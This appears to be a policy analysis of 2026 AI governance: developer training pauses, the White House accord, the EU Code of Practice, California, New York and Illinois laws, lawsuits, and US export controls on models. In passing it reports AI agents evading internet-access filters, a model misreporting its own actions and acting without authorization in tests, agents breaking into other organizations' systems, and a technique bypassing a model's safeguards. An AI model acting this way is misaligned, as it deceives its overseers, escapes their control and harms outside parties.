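OpenAI gave up more on its own than the accord called for from anyone. It paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, and in mid-September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Later that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it temporarily halted training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools after an agent got around filters on its internet access and used a public chatbot.

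In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, but in tests it misreported its own actions more often than the previous version and did things users had not authorized, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI planned to train it further as a basis for later models. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the company set "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

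The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished model without an agreement, but weaker evidence that it will do so for the sake of others. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so part of the danger was also a product defect. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it still had new products to sell.

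Rivals did not visibly match these steps at the time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's cancellation became public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). However, a company can keep selling models it has already trained while it delays the next one, so release dates don't show whether it has slowed its research.

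Anthropic announced such a delay on November 30, moving the start of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would be longer if progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also introduced a trial rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

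Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that some delay probably took place, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The waiting period has the same weakness, since safety research is exempt and the company decides what counts as safety research.

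The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but index funds had to buy them because the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarizes the argument that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind competitors. OpenAI was describing the assurance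 problem, though a developer that only wanted its rivals to slow down could make the same argument.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI didn't specify where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and developers don't yet have the common measure that a shared limit would need.

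### Fears of a cartel and doubts about substance

Some critics think the companies are coordinating too much. The American Conservative argues that a slowdown would create a cartel that protects Anthropic and other large companies, because new competitors could not afford to comply with the rules. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

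In an August post on X that The Code archived, someone speaking for Anthropic responded to the charge about new competitors, writing that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. Its preferred form of pacing would hold back only the very best models while others caught up, which would be a poor way to protect a lead. But this doesn't address Gomez's objection that a few companies in one country would set the limits for everyone, and a company near the front might still welcome a rule that spared it the cost of racing.

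Other critics worry that the companies have committed to too little. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in September that until companies made their measures firm and public, independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". In thezvi's view, the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The same objection could be made to the accord's terms.

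Zuckerberg defended the accord as a significant step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to controls and several layers of audits, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A shared minimum has some value even if the leading companies already exceed it, because the most careless developer may cause an accident that harms the rest. The accord will provide that minimum only if the auditors can find serious failings and the boards act on them.

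Amodei wrote in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he asked Congress to require embedded evaluators and to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain. He also wanted the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic had set for itself.

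## Voluntary commitments with a law behind them

Amodei wanted Congress to turn some of the companies' promises into law. Laws already back several voluntary AI commitments, but in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the company chooses | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether to sign, and which controls to adopt | Nothing specific to the accord |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether to follow the code | Duties that apply either way, with fines |
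| California and New York laws | What its safety framework promises | A duty to publish the framework and keep to it |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Whether to show the government a model before release | Nothing directly, but officials can restrict a model under other laws |

A company that leaves the accord risks little more than criticism. When banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, their obligations under it ended. But a company that refuses to sign the EU code still has to obey the law behind it.

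### A voluntary route to a legal duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

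The act describes these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to meet them, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show that they comply with the act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But unlike following a formal European standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied.

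Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted the whole code.

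The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the leading American developers signed the code a year before the Commission could penalize anyone, which suggests that they were preparing for enforcement. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether the code has made the developers' models safer.

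### How the EU's disinformation code changed

The EU had already tried to build a law around a voluntary code. In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation that had no law behind it. They promised, among other things, to label political advertising, close fake accounts and cut off advertising income to websites that spread falsehoods.

The Commission assessed the results in September 2020. It credited the code with making the companies' policies more open to scrutiny, but found that the companies applied it inconsistently across countries. The code also lacked agreed measures of success, and outsiders could not verify the companies' reports.

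A stronger version in 2022 had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and the largest platforms had to report every six months. Companies could still choose which commitments to accept. The EU also adopted the Digital Services Act that year, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. Fines under the act can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue.

Monitoring still found large gaps. In a 2023 pilot study of six platforms in three countries, disinformation was easiest to find on Twitter, which had left the code that May, and hardest to find on YouTube, which had stayed. This is weak evidence for the code, because Twitter had also cut its moderation staff under a new owner. In 2025 the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, evaluated reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. It found that the companies had only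 partly carried out many commitments and that outsiders still could not verify much of what the companies reported.

On July 1, 2025, the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they accepted. If a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission can consider that when deciding whether the platform has broken the act.

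Companies revised their commitments in January 2025, before the code gained its new status. Google withdrew from all the fact-checking commitments for its search engine and YouTube, as it had told the Commission it would. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, calculated that the large platforms had cut the number of measures they accepted by almost a third. The cuts included commitments on fact-checking and political advertising.

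Google's timing is good evidence that the code's approaching legal force mattered, but there were other reasons too. Google had already decided to stop selling political advertising in the EU because of a separate law, and American politics had turned against fact-checking.

The withdrawals may have changed the companies' promises more than their conduct. Google had never made fact-checking part of its content moderation, so dropping the commitment mostly brought its promises into line with its practice. Companies that left the code also remained subject to the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million under the act, partly for an inadequate public archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data, both subjects that the code covers.

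### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to keep promises that they largely write themselves. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those that earn over $500 million a year, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. These large developers must:

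- publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state
- regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance with the framework

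Catastrophic risks include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. The version legislators passed in June would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds outside audits, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

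| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The same could happen with outside certification in the chemical industry.

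These laws settle some questions that the earlier promises left open. SB 53 sets a deadline for safety reports, which would have prevented much of the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also covers every large developer that reaches its thresholds, including companies that never made those promises. A developer therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will gain by publishing nothing.

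The law does little to stop a company from choosing a weak framework or weakening it later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

California's fines are also small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.01 percent of that revenue, for one violation in California, while an EU fine could reach $300 million. If skipping a safeguard let the company release a major model a few weeks earlier, it could easily earn more than $1 million by doing so. California's penalty therefore deters mainly through publicity and the risk that a court will count many violations.

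### The first attempts at enforcement

Johnston's group, The Midas Project, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

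OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested it could not. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nolan also notes that OpenAI had no definitive test of a model's ability to work independently.

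The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute shows the limits of holding a company to its own text. A judge can enforce a clear promise, but ambiguous wording gives the company a defense even when the company wrote that wording itself, as it did here.

California did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face, but it relied on older and broader laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. According to the complaint, OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

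The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those orders could matter much more than the penalties.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. Lawyers saw a risk in the 2023 commitments that the authorities could treat a broken promise as deception, and the suit is an example of that risk. OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court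 has ruled on the claims.

### Does enforceability lead companies to promise less?

A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also reduce theirs by putting their legal commitments in a separate document.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it uses for the EU code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The company's older Preparedness Framework remains in place and covers practices that go beyond the law. Someone who accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework would therefore have a case under SB 53 only if they could show that OpenAI had also broken the governance framework, or had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks.

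The legal document is stronger in at least one respect. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the governance framework covers harmful manipulation because the EU code requires it. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

In the governance framework, OpenAI also makes a fairly strong promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. To assess how much a model helps with known biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's careless release does not make OpenAI's model look safer. However, OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that such a judgment broke the framework.

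Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, as GovAI notes. SB 53 had just taken effect when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but the law was probably not the cause, because the company gave different reasons and the separate framework already limited the legal risk from its voluntary policy.

The evidence that companies promise less when their promises are enforceable is therefore stronger for the disinformation code than for AI, where companies have weakened their promises both with and without a law behind them. The separate documents do suggest that the most ambitious promises will stay outside the reach of laws like SB 53 unless legislators specify what a framework must promise. The EU act goes further in this direction, because its duties to assess and reduce risk apply even to companies that reject the code.

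### Cooperation under threat

The US government has taken a less formal approach. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release.

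Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government was concerned about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process based on technical facts.

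The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule meant to keep sensitive items from foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

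The government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Meanwhile, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, as the government had requested. The government approved a broad release about two weeks later.

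Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can use a model. No company is likely to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so Conner considers the framework voluntary "in name only". He also warns that a president could use this power to favor one company or punish another.

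The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that the government restricted Anthropic's models because they were dangerous. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation. But he added that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Both remarks support Conner's view that refusing to cooperate carries a penalty.

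Still, the arrangement is less settled than the term "licensing system" suggests. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and the executive order cites none. A court could also reject the department's use of export controls. The threat works only as long as companies think resisting would be worse for them than complying.

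The framework's secrecy also weakens the approach as a way of coordinating developers. The administration finished the framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that it was still unpublished. Developers therefore cannot work out together what the government expects or promise one another to meet the same standard. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the capability levels that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. The government long did something similar with encryption, publishing the key lengths that brought a product under export controls.

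The government's June order also gave Anthropic's rivals an advantage for almost three weeks, because they continued to sell their models while Anthropic was restricted. A common rule would have reduced every company's fear of falling behind. The Atlantic Council adds that developers may stop sharing information with the government if it can lead to a shutdown. It recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer.
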